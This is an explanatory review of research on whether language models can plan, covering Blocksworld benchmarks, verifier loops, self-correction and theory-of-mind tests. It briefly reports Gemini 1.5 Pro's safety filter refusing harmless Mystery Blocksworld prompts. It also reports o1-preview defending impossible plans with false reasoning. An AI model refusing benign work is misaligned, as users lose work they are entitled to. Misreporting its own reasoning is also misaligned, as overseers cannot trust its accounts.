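The same position paper describes a test on travel planning, where critics checked requirements such as the budget. The critics could reject bad plans, but the model still had to produce a good one. Earlier prompting methods had achieved a success rate of at most 0.7% with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The loop improved on the baselines about sixfold within ten rounds, which would be only about 4% if the starting point was 0.7%.

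### Which part of the loop does the work?

A loop gives the model more tries, feedback on its errors, and a signal to stop. To separate these effects, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati tested GPT-4 on 100 problems in each of four domains (*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, 2024). In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. In graph coloring, the player colors the points of a network with a limited number of colors so that no two connected points match. The other two were ordinary and obfuscated Blocksworld.

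| Condition | Game of 24 | Graph coloring | Blocksworld | Obfuscated Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 5% | 16% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-4 criticizes its own answers | 3% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Sound verifier, "wrong, try again" | 36% | 38% | 60% | 10% |
| Sound verifier, first error | 38% | 37% | 87% | 8% |
| Sound verifier, all errors | – | 34% | 83% | 6% |
| 15 separate tries, sound verifier picks | 28% | 40% | 68% | 9% |
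| 25 separate tries, sound verifier picks | 42% | 44% | 72% | 14% |
| Most common of 15 answers | 6% | 14% | 42% | 4% |

In the conditions with separate tries, GPT-4 received the same prompt each time, with no mention of earlier failures, and the verifier accepted the first correct answer. This often worked as well as giving GPT-4 feedback on its errors, and it was cheaper because the prompt did not grow with each failed attempt. Stechly and colleagues concluded that most of the gain came from having enough guesses and a sound verifier, and that the content of the feedback mattered little.

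That conclusion fits three of the domains but not Blocksworld. There, GPT-4 got 87% of problems right when it was told its first error, compared with 60% when it was told only that its answer was wrong and 68% when it had 15 separate tries. Those gaps are too large to dismiss as chance. The feedback was probably more useful in Blocksworld because an unmet precondition often shows how to fix the plan. If the red block isn't clear, the model should first move whatever is on top of it. In the Game of 24, learning that an expression equals 18 doesn't help much in finding one that equals 24.

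### Why self-criticism helped in only one domain

Many researchers expected models to improve by criticizing their own answers, partly because checking a solution is often easier than finding one. Kambhampati objects that this is true of algorithms, and that checking need not be easier for a model that retrieves likely text. The results of checking depend on how often the checker rejects correct answers and accepts wrong ones.

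| GPT-4 as checker | Game of 24 | Graph coloring | Blocksworld | Obfuscated Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers rejected | 20.7% | 95.8% | 15.5% | 97.1% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 10.4% | 6.5% | 18.6% | 0.5% |

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, provide a way to calculate the effect. Suppose a model's answers are correct with probability *p*, and the checker accepts a share *a* of correct answers and a share *f* of wrong ones. If the model keeps trying until the checker accepts an answer, the probability that this answer is correct is

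*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Lu and colleagues call the difference between this value and *p* the verifier gain. The gain is positive only if *a* is greater than *f*, meaning that a correct answer is more likely to pass than a wrong one. The formula assumes unlimited tries, each as likely to be correct as the first.

In Blocksworld, GPT-4 accepted 53 of its own 55 correct plans and 17 of its 45 wrong ones. Rejecting the other 28 wrong plans gave it another chance at those problems. With *p* = 0.40, the formula gives about 63%, not far from the observed 55%.

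In graph coloring, GPT-4 rejected almost every correct answer. At that rate, if its first attempts solved 16 problems, it would accept only about one of those solutions. But these rejections don't fully explain the fall to 2%. If later answers had been as good as the first ones, the same error rates would have left about 13% correct after 15 rounds. The later answers must have been worse, probably because of GPT-4's bad feedback, which often cited connections that didn't exist.

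In obfuscated Blocksworld, GPT-4 also rejected nearly all correct plans, and the score fell from 4% to 0%. In the Game of 24, the score fell from 5% to 3%, a difference of only two problems. GPT-4 rejected about a fifth of the correct answers in that game, and the loop ended whenever it accepted a wrong one.

The prompts for the Game of 24 also gave GPT-4 little room to reason. The solver had to write its answer first, and the checker could reply only in a fixed format. When Stechly and colleagues let the checker reason first, it rejected only 4.3% of correct answers and accepted 0.2% of wrong ones. The score with self-criticism then rose from 3% to 32%, close to the 38% with a sound verifier, although the checker used about 17 times as many output tokens. Reasoning first helped little in other tests, with scores of 0% in graph coloring, 53% in Blocksworld and 5% in its obfuscated version.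 The claim that self-criticism doesn't work should therefore be qualified by the test conditions, including whether the checker may write out its steps.

### What repeated tries reveal

If GPT-4 had the same 5% chance per try of solving any Game of 24 problem, it would fail all 25 tries at a problem with probability 0.95²⁵ ≈ 0.28. It would then solve about 72% of the problems, but it solved 42%. The same calculation overestimates the result in all four domains.

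| Domain | Single answer | 15 tries: expected | 15 tries: observed | 25 tries: expected | 25 tries: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 54% | 28% | 72% | 42% |
| Graph coloring | 16% | 93% | 40% | 99% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | over 99% | 68% | over 99% | 72% |
| Obfuscated Blocksworld | 4% | 46% | 9% | 64% | 14% |

The likely reason is that GPT-4's successes were concentrated in some of the problems. For example, if it had a 10% chance of solving any given problem in half the Game of 24 set and no chance on the rest, its average would still be 5%, but 25 tries at each problem would solve only about 46% of them. Extra tries add little on problems that a model almost always or almost never solves. How concentrated the successes are also depends on how much randomness the tester allows, because a model that repeats almost the same answer gains little from another try.

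With 150 tries per problem and a sound verifier, GPT-4 solved 70% of the Game of 24 problems. It needed only one correct answer among its tries, because the verifier would identify it. Taking the most common of 15 answers instead solved only 6%. But in this game, GPT-4 could recognize most of its own correct answers when it reasoned before judging them.

### The same dispute about self-correction

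A similar disagreement arose over everyday reasoning. Several papers had reported that models could correct their own answers when asked to review them. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that some of the reported gains had relied on the answer key. The testers had checked each answer against the key and stopped asking for revisions once it was correct, so models could fix wrong answers but had no chance to spoil correct ones.

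Huang and colleagues ran the procedure with and without the key, allowing up to two rounds of revision. The table shows their results on the GSM8K word problems and on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday matters.

| Model and test | First answer | Revised, stopping when correct | Revised twice without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
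| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

The answer key helps especially on multiple-choice questions. Stechly and colleagues point out that even a very simple program will eventually find the correct option if it never repeats a rejected one. Some of the drop in scores without the key may be due to the wording of the prompts, since one told the model to find problems with its answer, implying that there were some. More neutral prompts lowered the scores of GPT-4 Turbo, another OpenAI model, by less. None of the prompts raised its GSM8K score, but the best one lowered it only from 91.5% to 91.0%, or by one question in 200.

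Two other comparisons had also favored self-correction. In one, copies of a model debated their answers. This method scored 83.0% on GSM8K using nine responses, while a majority vote among nine responses scored 88.2%. In the other, a model was asked to write a text containing 20 to 30 given concepts and then to add any it had missed. The first prompt had never clearly said that all the concepts were required. When Huang and colleagues added this instruction, the first attempt covered 81.8% of the concepts, more than the earlier method had covered after correction. Self-correction then reduced this to 75.1%.

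Both claims about self-correction are true under the conditions in which they were tested. Models improved when an answer key was used to determine when they should stop, but not when they had to decide for themselves. Huang and colleagues object that a person who already has the answer has little reason to ask a model. This objection does not apply to VAL, which can check a plan for a problem that nobody has solved. Tests can check computer code in a similar way, and Huang and colleagues recommend using such feedback where it is available.

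### Who deserves the credit?

A verifier can grade a finished answer or help produce it. In the tests of single answers, VAL only graded GPT-4's finished plans, which would have been the same without it. When VAL's messages were fed back to GPT-4, they changed what it wrote next. When GPT-4 made 15 separate tries, it received no feedback, but VAL's checks determined which plan was returned. To find out whether a verifier helped produce an answer, a tester can ask whether the final answer would change if the verifier ran only after the system had committed to one.

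There is a good case for giving GPT-4 the credit. VAL never proposes an action, so GPT-4 wrote every step of each successful plan. Valmeekam and colleagues also gave GPT-4's plans to LPG, a conventional planning program that repairs a starting plan until it works. In Blocksworld, LPG needed an average of 8.9 search steps when it started from GPT-4's plan, 15.8 from an empty plan and 20.1 from a random one, so even GPT-4's unsuccessful plans must often have contained useful information. In the obfuscated version of Blocksworld, GPT-4's plans gave LPG no advantage over an empty one.

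The case for crediting the whole system is that GPT-4 could not reliably identify which of its plans worked. Kambhampati compares people who keep prompting a model until it answers correctly to the questioners of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to their unintended cues. An automatic verifier avoids such cues, but it may still give the model information. A bare rejection indicates only that the model must try again, while VAL's description of the first error shows where the plan failed. VAL should therefore get more credit for the 87% in Blocksworld than for the 68% from separate tries.

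The people who wrote the rules in PDDL deserve some credit too. With those rules, a conventional planner can often solve the problem using far less computing than a language model, as *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* acknowledges. The loop between model and checker is more useful for problems where people can write checks but have no program that finds solutions. The success rate of the whole system is the relevant measure for someone who has such checks, while the score for single answers is more relevant to someone who plans to act on the model's first answer.

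Newer models make it harder to separate planning from checking. Lu and colleagues searched models' answers for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, both trained to reason at length, but in only 1–2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Such a phrase doesn't prove that the model checked anything, but a separate round of self-checking added almost nothing for the reasoning models, perhaps because they had already done it. Across the 21 post-trained models in this part of the study, checking worked best when the checker came from a different family of models. A reasoning model in autonomous mode has no outside checker, but it may still reject several plans before it answers.

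## Did better models settle the planning dispute?

GPT-4 may have scored low in autonomous mode because language models can't plan without help, or because GPT-4 itself was too weak. Researchers could find out which by giving later models the same kind of test, again without help. Reasoning models changed one condition by writing a long chain of thought before answering, but they produce that text themselves, so the tests still count as autonomous. Scores rose sharply, and by 2026 the best model solved about as many competition problems as the best conventional planning programs.

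### The same problem under other names

Much of the case against GPT-4 rested on obfuscated problems. Mystery Blocksworld, the best-known example, uses these substitutions:

| Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|
| Pick up *a* from the table | Attack *a* |
| Unstack *a* from *b* | Feast *a* from *b* |
| Put down *a* | Succumb *a* |
| Stack *a* on *b* | Overcome *a* from *b* |
| *a* is on *b* | *a* craves *b* |
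| *a* is clear | Province *a* |
| *a* is on the table | Planet *a* |
| The hand is empty | Harmony |
| The hand holds *a* | Pain *a* |

Suppose *b* craves *c* and the goal is for *c* to crave *b*. Only "overcome *c* from *b*" can achieve this, and it requires "pain *c*" and "province *b*". "Attack *c*" produces "pain *c*", but it requires "province *c*", which becomes true only after "feast *b* from *c*". Working backwards gives the plan: feast *b* from *c*, succumb *b*, attack *c*, overcome *c* from *b*. In terms of blocks, the hand takes *b* off *c*, puts it on the table, picks up *c* and stacks it on *b*.

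A classical planner, a conventional program that searches for a valid sequence of actions, handles both versions the same way. It only matches preconditions against facts, so changing "clear" to "province" throughout doesn't change the result.

Given one solved example, GPT-4 scored 34% on the version with ordinary names but only 4% on the renamed version. Critics reasoned that a model working from the stated rules should do about equally well on both, whereas one retrieving familiar plans about blocks would fail once the familiar words were gone. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, tested this further by giving GPT-4 a full translation back to the ordinary names and suggesting that it use them to work out the answer. Language models translate well, so GPT-4 should have come close to its ordinary score, but it reached only 10%.

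That result is good evidence that GPT-4 could not combine translating and planning, even though it could do some of each separately. It does not show that the original drop came entirely from retrieval, because words such as "attack" and "craves" have meanings of their own that can interfere with the task. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, did not answer the Mystery Blocksworld prompts because its safety filter treated them as potentially dangerous. A model might also use familiar names to keep track of the facts while still working out the plan itself.

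In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed an increasing share of the terms in Blocksworld problems while leaving the possible moves and the shortest plans unchanged. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with no renaming to 40.0% with everything renamed. The model never refused to answer, but more of its actions were impossible or written incorrectly. Names therefore affect success even when the underlying problem is equally hard. But retrieving familiar plans does not easily explain how the model still solved 40% of the problems with no familiar names.

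### o1-preview in September 2024

OpenAI's o1-preview was the first widely available reasoning model. Within a week of its release, Valmeekam and colleagues ran it on the PlanBench problems that earlier models had failed. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), a fuller study that soon followed, added the Logistics problems in the table.

| Problems | Best earlier model | o1-preview | Average time for o1-preview |
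|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks (600) | 62.6% | 97.8% | 40 seconds |
| Mystery Blocksworld (600) | 4.3% | 52.8% | 83 seconds |
| Blocksworld with random strings (600) | 0% | 37.3% | 111 seconds |
| Logistics (200) | – | 94% | 84 seconds |
| Logistics with random strings (200) | – | 52% | 167 seconds |
| Blocksworld, 6–20 blocks (110) | – | 23.63% | – |

The researchers added the random strings because the vocabulary of Mystery Blocksworld had been public since 2022 and o1-preview might have seen it in training. They also changed the prompt format, so the fall from 52.8% to 37.3% may not be due to the random strings alone. Even so, 37.3% was well above the zeros that earlier models had scored. The smaller o1-mini scored only 3.5% on the same problems.

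Each of the 110 longer problems needed at least 20 steps, and most of the ones o1-preview solved needed fewer than 28. The researchers took this as a sign that its planning was not robust. They also noticed that the model's reasoning seemed to stop growing at a certain length, which may have lowered its score.

The researchers also tested whether o1-preview could recognize that no plan existed. They took 100 Blocksworld problems and added an impossible requirement to each goal, such as having *c* on *d* and *d* on *c*. The model identified 27% of them as unsolvable. For 19% it returned an empty plan without explanation, and for the other 54% it wrote a full plan that could not work. It once defended such a plan by arguing that *a* was on *c* because *a* was on *b* and *b* was on *c*. On the version with random strings, it recognized only 16% of the unsolvable problems and wrongly called 11.5%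 of the solvable ones impossible.

Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved every solvable problem in the 600-problem sets in an average of 0.265 seconds on a personal computer, at almost no cost. The average was 0.12 seconds in the later study. o1-preview cost $42.12 per 100 problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4, with no guarantee that its plans were correct.

Valmeekam and colleagues accepted that o1 differed from earlier models. They had described those models as "approximate retrievers", but thought o1 had been trained to be an "approximate reasoner". They classified it as a large reasoning model (LRM) rather than an LLM, so they could still maintain that LLMs can't plan.

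### Language models against competition planners

PlanBench's standard Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp set a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) and updated it with newer models in 2026. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The largest Blocksworld tasks had 477 blocks, and some plans had more than 1,000 steps.

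Each model had one attempt per task and no tools. The prompt contained the rules and the task in PDDL, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes, such as using an action that does not exist. VAL checked the finished plans but gave the models no feedback. The classical planners had up to 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory for each task. Any valid plan counted, regardless of length.

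| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, obfuscated names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (classical) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |

DecStar and Scorpion Maidu had each won a track of the 2023 competition. Gemini 3.1 Pro clearly performed at a similar level, but its lead of 11 tasks, with a single attempt at each, is too small to show that it was the better planner. In the obfuscated version, which replaced every name with a random string, Gemini solved only three fewer tasks than Scorpion Maidu.

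The totals hide large differences between domains.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, obfuscated | Scorpion Maidu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 34 | 31 | 29 |
| Childsnack: making and serving sandwiches | 44 | 40 | 23 |
| Floortile: painting a pattern on tiles | 25 | 18 | 21 |
| Miconic: running an elevator | 36 | 35 | 45 |
| Rovers: coordinating planetary rovers | 16 | 15 | 31 |
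| Sokoban: pushing boxes into place | 15 | 14 | 22 |
| Spanner: collecting spanners to tighten nuts | 45 | 44 | 30 |
| Transport: delivering packages | 30 | 34 | 33 |

Gemini did best where the same pattern of actions repeats, as in Childsnack and Spanner, and was weak in Rovers and Sokoban. The classical planners also had different strengths. Someone who knew to use the best of the three in each domain would have solved 253 tasks, eight more than Gemini. Improvement in language models may be uneven too. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* found evidence of two planning abilities that respond differently to a larger model and to a chain of thought.

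A model can still recognize an obfuscated problem by its structure. Corrêa and colleagues examined Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning and found that it consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport behind the random strings, for example by noticing a grid on which something pushes boxes. It never identified the other four domains. With obfuscation, the number of tasks it solved fell by seven in each group, from 104 to 97 in the recognized domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. If its success had depended on recognition, it should have lost many more tasks in the domains it did not identify. This is good evidence against simple retrieval, but it is not conclusive, because Google's public interface shows only a summary of the model's reasoning and Gemini may have recognized a domain without the summary naming it.

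The language models needed far more computing power than the classical planners, which ran on a single processor core and typically took seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory on specialized chips, and Corrêa and colleagues estimate that language models use orders of magnitude more energy than the planners. Gemini 3.1 Pro could still plan when the names were obfuscated, but it wrote much longer chains of thought, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens.

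Other tests of recent models give less consistent results. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, ran 50 Mystery Blocksworld problems three times on each model. Without a planner, Gemini-3-flash solved 97.0% and GPT-5.4 solved 33.3%. When GPT-5.4 instead translated the problems into PDDL, with help correcting its translation, and passed them to a classical planner, the success rate was 100%. So GPT-5.4 could interpret the disguised problems well enough to restate them.

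The 33.3% score is probably a poor measure of GPT-5.4's ability. Across four PlanBench domains, GPT-5.4 averaged about 28% without a planner, far below the 76.6% of GPT-5-mini, an earlier and smaller model. A difference in settings, such as how much GPT-5.4 could reason before answering, would explain this better than a loss of ability. The scoring was also less reliable than VAL's because GPT-5-mini judged each plan by comparing it with a reference answer. Most planning problems have several valid solutions, so GPT-5-mini may have rejected valid plans that differed from the reference.

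### Valid plans and shortest plans

A plan that moves every block twice as often as necessary can still be valid. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, therefore asked how often Gemini 3 Pro found the shortest possible plan. They designed Blocksworld problems for which a formula gives the answer. If *T* is the set of blocks that must end up in the goal tower, and depth(*b*) is the number of blocks on top of *b* at the start, the shortest plan has

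*C* = Σ 2 · depth(*b*) + 2(|*T*| − 1)

actions, where the sum covers every *b* in *T*. Each block in the way costs two actions, one to unstack it and one to put it down. Each goal block except the lowest costs two more, to pick it up and stack it. In one of their problems, the goal is to put block 3 on block 16. Block 3 has seven blocks on top of it and block 16 has three, so the shortest plan has 2 × (7 + 3) + 2 × (2 − 1) = 22 actions. Gemini found it.

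The researchers compared Gemini with LAMA on four sets of increasingly large problems.

| What increases | Gemini 3 Pro: valid plans | Gemini 3 Pro: shortest plans | LAMA: valid plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height of the towers | 13 of 48 | 13 | 2 |
| Number of towers, one goal block in each | 14 of 43 | 9 | 5 |
| Height, towers and goal blocks together | 16 of 33 | 16 | 7 |
| Number of towers, two goal blocks in each | 18 of 50 | 5 | 10 |

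Gemini's working plans were often as short as possible, but about two-thirds of its attempts failed. The paper's main text gives a success rate of about 58% for both sets that increase the number of towers, which does not match the detailed counts of 14 out of 43 and 18 out of 50. The comparison with LAMA is less favorable to classical planners than the competition test, because they had 60 seconds per problem instead of 30 minutes.

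These problems also make the shortest plan unusually easy to find. When no two goal blocks share a tower, a planner can clear each block and then build the goal tower from the bottom up. With two goal blocks in each tower, the order of clearing matters more, and only 5 of Gemini's 18 valid plans were the shortest possible. Most of the others were about 25–35% too long. The results show that Gemini can follow an efficient method on very large problems of a convenient kind, but they are weak evidence that it can find shortest plans in general. Corrêa and colleagues consider classical planners still decisively better at that.

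Bohnet and colleagues also rewrote the first three sets as problems about moving nodes in a graph, with no mention of blocks, tables or hands. Gemini solved 41 of these versions, compared with 43 of the originals. Unlike random strings, terms like "root", "leaf" and "detach" have meanings of their own. Gemini's success with them suggests that its method did not depend on the story about blocks.

### When the verifier moves into training

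Kambhampati and his group have explained the improvement in a way that keeps part of their original view. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper that objects to calling models' intermediate text "thinking", describe the training of reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 roughly as follows:

1. Developers collect many problems whose answers a program can check.
2. The model writes a chain of thought and an answer for each problem, usually several times.
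3. The program checks the final answers, but not the steps that led to them.
4. Training adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to produce text that ends in a correct answer.

The verifier is therefore used during training, whereas LLM-Modulo uses it during the test. Training stores some of the verifier's effect in the weights. The group calls this "compiling" the verifier's signal into the model, which then needs fewer tries to find a correct answer. On this view, the later successes partly support the old claim that language models need a verifier, because the models still depend on one during training.

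The group also warns against treating a chain of thought as a record of how the model found its answer. They examined models that other researchers had trained to imitate the steps of a search algorithm. Many of the written steps broke the algorithm's rules, even in some cases where the final answer was correct. Bohnet and colleagues found that Gemini used about 47 reasoning tokens per step of the shortest plan, and they take this steady ratio as a sign that Gemini simulates the plan step by step. The ratio fits that explanation, but the invalid steps in the other models are a reason for caution, because a token count cannot show that each step was sound.

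*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) supports the opposite conclusion about credit. It describes the same use of verifiers in training, but emphasizes that the trained model can split a problem into smaller ones and build on its own written text. Once training has changed a model's weights, what the model can do with them is its own ability, just as a pianist can still play after the teacher who corrected her mistakes has left the room. The test of credit used for GPT-4 also supports crediting the model. In the competition tasks, VAL ran only after the model had finished, so removing it would not have changed any plan. Kambhampati and colleagues themselves note that DeepSeek-R1 runs without a verifier after training.

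A model trained with a verifier might learn to plan only in the kinds of problem it has practiced. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) reports an experiment with a small model of 1.7 billion weights, fine-tuned on 40,000 examples from ten planning domains. The model produced valid plans for 82.9% of new problems in those domains but for none in two unfamiliar ones. Using VAL's verdicts as a reward roughly halved the training needed to reach its best performance, but it still solved no problems in the unfamiliar domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro is far more capable, and the result may not carry over to it. However, the competition domains were all public before its training, so its 245 solutions show that it can handle new tasks but not that it can plan in an entirely new domain.

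### What remains of "LLMs can't plan"

Better models settled one factual question in the dispute, which was whether language models can plan on their own. The claim that they cannot was largely accurate for the models of 2022 to mid-2024. In autonomous mode, the best of them solved fewer than two-thirds of Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, and fewer than 5% when the names were disguised. But the claim was false for language models in general. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced valid plans for 245 much harder tasks, and for 231 when every name was replaced by a random string. Different test conditions do not explain this improvement, since the later tests also ruled out outside help.

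The newer systems still count as evidence against the general claim, even if they are called LRMs. Kambhampati and colleagues describe DeepSeek-R1 as a transformer-based language model with additional training, so by their own account a reasoning model is still a language model. The claim may still hold if "LLM" means only a model without that training, but it then excludes the models that most people now mean by the term.

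Some of the group's other arguments were about guarantees. A planner such as Fast Downward returns only valid plans, while a language model can return an invalid one without any sign of error. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 115 of the 360 competition tasks, and a user without VAL would have had no sure way to tell which. That is a good reason to keep a verifier in any system where a bad plan could do harm. But the lack of a guarantee doesn't show that language models can't plan, since people can plan and they make invalid plans too.

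It is still unclear how the models find their plans. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more of the obfuscated tasks than we would expect if it only retrieved plans associated with familiar words. It may still retrieve general methods. In Blocksworld, it often put every block on the table and then built the goal towers from scratch, a well-known strategy that works for any number of blocks. Most of us would say a person was planning if they remembered that method and carried it out correctly on a new problem with hundreds of blocks.

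## Do language models understand what others believe, or only familiar test stories?

Critics suspected GPT-4 of recalling familiar plans instead of working them out, and its answers to questions about people's beliefs raised a similar suspicion. "Theory of mind" is the ability to work out what others know, want or believe. In February 2023, Michal Kosinski of Stanford University suggested that language models might have acquired this ability as a by-product of learning language. Tomer Ullman of Harvard University then changed a few details in two of Kosinski's stories, and the best model in the study answered questions about the changed versions incorrectly.

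### One story about a bag of popcorn

Tests of theory of mind often use a story in which someone has a false belief, because if the belief were true, a child could answer correctly by describing the facts and ignoring what the person believes. In one story from *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023; journal version 2024), Sam finds a bag she has never seen before. It is full of popcorn, but its label says "chocolate". She reads the label without looking inside.

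The model then completes two sentences in separate runs. In one, Sam opens the bag and can clearly see that it is full of ___, where the right answer is "popcorn". In the other, she calls a friend to say that she has just found a bag full of ___, where the right answer is "chocolate". To reach the second answer by reasoning, a model has to notice that Sam's only information is the label, infer what she believes, and predict her words from that belief instead of from the facts.

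This is called an unexpected-contents test. In an unexpected-transfer test, an object moves while someone is away. For example, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, and Mark then moves the cat to a box. When John returns, he should look for the cat in the basket, where he left it.

GPT-4 gave the right answer about Sam in all 1,000 of its responses. Kosinski also gave it the story one sentence at a time. After the first sentence, which mentions only the popcorn, GPT-4 almost always had Sam say "popcorn". Its answers shifted towards "chocolate" when the label appeared, and shifted completely once the story ruled out her looking inside.

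### Sixteen right answers for one solved task

A model could pass this test by repeating the label, or by assuming that characters in such stories are always wrong. Kosinski therefore added three controls to each task, in which a small change gives the person a true belief. For the popcorn story, they were as follows:

| Version | What Sam should say | How often GPT-4 said it |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Chocolate | 100% |
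| Sam opens the bag and looks inside | Popcorn | 88.5% |
| The label says "popcorn" | Popcorn | 99.7% |
| A cousin tells Sam to ignore the label, and she believes it | Popcorn | 99.6% |

Each of the four versions also had a reversed form, with the popcorn and chocolate swapped. That made eight stories per task, each with two sentences to complete, and a task counted as solved only if the model got all 16 prompts right. Someone choosing between the two words at random would solve about one task in 65,536. Even a model with a 98% chance of getting each prompt right would solve only about 72% of the tasks, if its errors were independent.

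The study used 40 tasks, half of each type. Its first version, *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023), had no true-belief controls, and adding them greatly changed the results.

| Model | First version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, davinci-001 (2020) | about 40% | 0% |
| GPT-3, davinci-002 (January 2022) | 70% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5, davinci-003 (November 2022) | 90% | 20% |
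| ChatGPT-3.5-turbo (March 2023) | – | 20% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 95% | 75% |

Revising the stories to remove unintended clues lowered davinci-003's score from 90% to 60%, and adding the controls lowered it to 20%. GPT-4 solved 90% of the unexpected-contents tasks but only 60% of the transfer tasks.

Kosinski compared these scores with an analysis of 178 studies of children. GPT-4's 75% matched the average for six-year-olds, while a score of 20% was below the average for three-year-olds. The comparison is rough because the children took ordinary false-belief tests that were scored more leniently. Van Duijn and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, gave models and children aged 7 to 10 the same tasks, including questions about non-literal language. GPT models with extra training to follow instructions often did better than the children, while models without that training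 mostly failed.

### Ullman's eight alterations

Ullman (2023) tested GPT-3.5 in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. GPT-3.5 had the highest score in the version of the study he was responding to. He made four changes each to the popcorn story and the cat story. The percentages are the probabilities the model gave to its answers.

| Change | Why it should be easy | GPT-3.5's answer |
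|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Sam can see the popcorn | Sam believes it is chocolate (95%) |
| Sam can't read | The label tells her nothing | Chocolate (98%) |
| A friend told Sam about the popcorn, and she believes the friend | She knows the label is wrong | Chocolate (97%) |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label | She knows what she put in | Chocolate (87%) |
| The cat's containers are transparent | John can see the cat when he returns | John thinks it is where he left it (94%) |
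| The cat is on the containers, not in them | John looks around and can see it | Where he left it (97%) |
| Mark calls John to say he will move the cat, and John believes him | John knows where it will be | Where he left it (97%) |
| The question is about Mark | Mark moved the cat himself | Mark thinks it is where John left it (99%) |

In most of these stories, someone who tracks beliefs can find the answer immediately by considering what each person has seen, heard or done. GPT-3.5 instead gave the answer that would have been right in the standard story.

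Some of the alterations make clearer tests than others. If Sam can't read and can't see inside the bag, she has no reason to believe it holds either food, yet the model still had to complete the sentence. The story about Mark also includes a remark that neither man knows what happened while they were away, which might suggest that the cat had moved again.

With the transparent bag, GPT-3.5 did better on another sentence, about what Sam, delighted to have found the bag, loves eating. It favored "popcorn", with a probability of 58%. Ullman had originally reported a wrong answer here too, but found that an accidental double space in his prompt had made the model favor "chocolate". Because an extra space can change the answer, this result is weak evidence for either side.

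### How much should a few failures count?

Ullman compares the model to a machine that gets 100 simple products such as 3 × 7 right and then fails on 213 × 261. It averages 99%, but the one failure suggests that it memorized answers instead of learning to multiply. He adds that researchers should start by strongly presuming that machines lack theory of mind, because people readily see minds where there are none.

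Kosinski replies that Ullman chose two of the 40 tasks, so his examples cannot show how often the model fails. He also argues that failures cannot prove a model lacks theory of mind, just as a flock of white swans cannot prove that there are no black ones. A model may fail for another reason. GPT-3.5, for example, might have failed the transparent-bag task because it did not understand transparency.

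The argument about swans is a good answer to the claim that the model can never track a belief, but it does not support the claim that the model has a general ability, which covers all ordinary stories about beliefs, including the altered ones. Kosinski's final results also largely agree with Ullman's about the model they both tested, since davinci-003 solved only a fifth of the tasks once the controls were in place. One of those controls, the cousin's phone call, closely resembles Ullman's story about the friend.

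*Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Shapira and colleagues, 2023) supplied the missing failure rate by applying Ullman's alterations to Kosinski's stories more widely. When the mislabelled container was transparent, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each answered correctly only 18.8% of the time. Guessing between the label and the actual contents would give about 50%, so both models were usually following the label. After testing models on six kinds of task, Shapira and colleagues concluded that they had some of the abilities involved, but that these were far from robust.

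### What GPT-4 missed about the transparent container

GPT-4 usually gave the right answer when the story said that Sam opened the bag and looked inside, but it failed when she could see through the bag. Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues investigated why in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2025) by adding one missing inference at a time. They used 14 stories like the one about Sam and collected 20 answers to each.

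| Addition to the transparent-container story | GPT-4 right |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| "See-through" replaces "transparent" | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 40% |
| She looks and recognizes what the label says | 27% |
| She looks and visualizes what is inside | 56% |
| She looks and recognizes what is inside | 90% |

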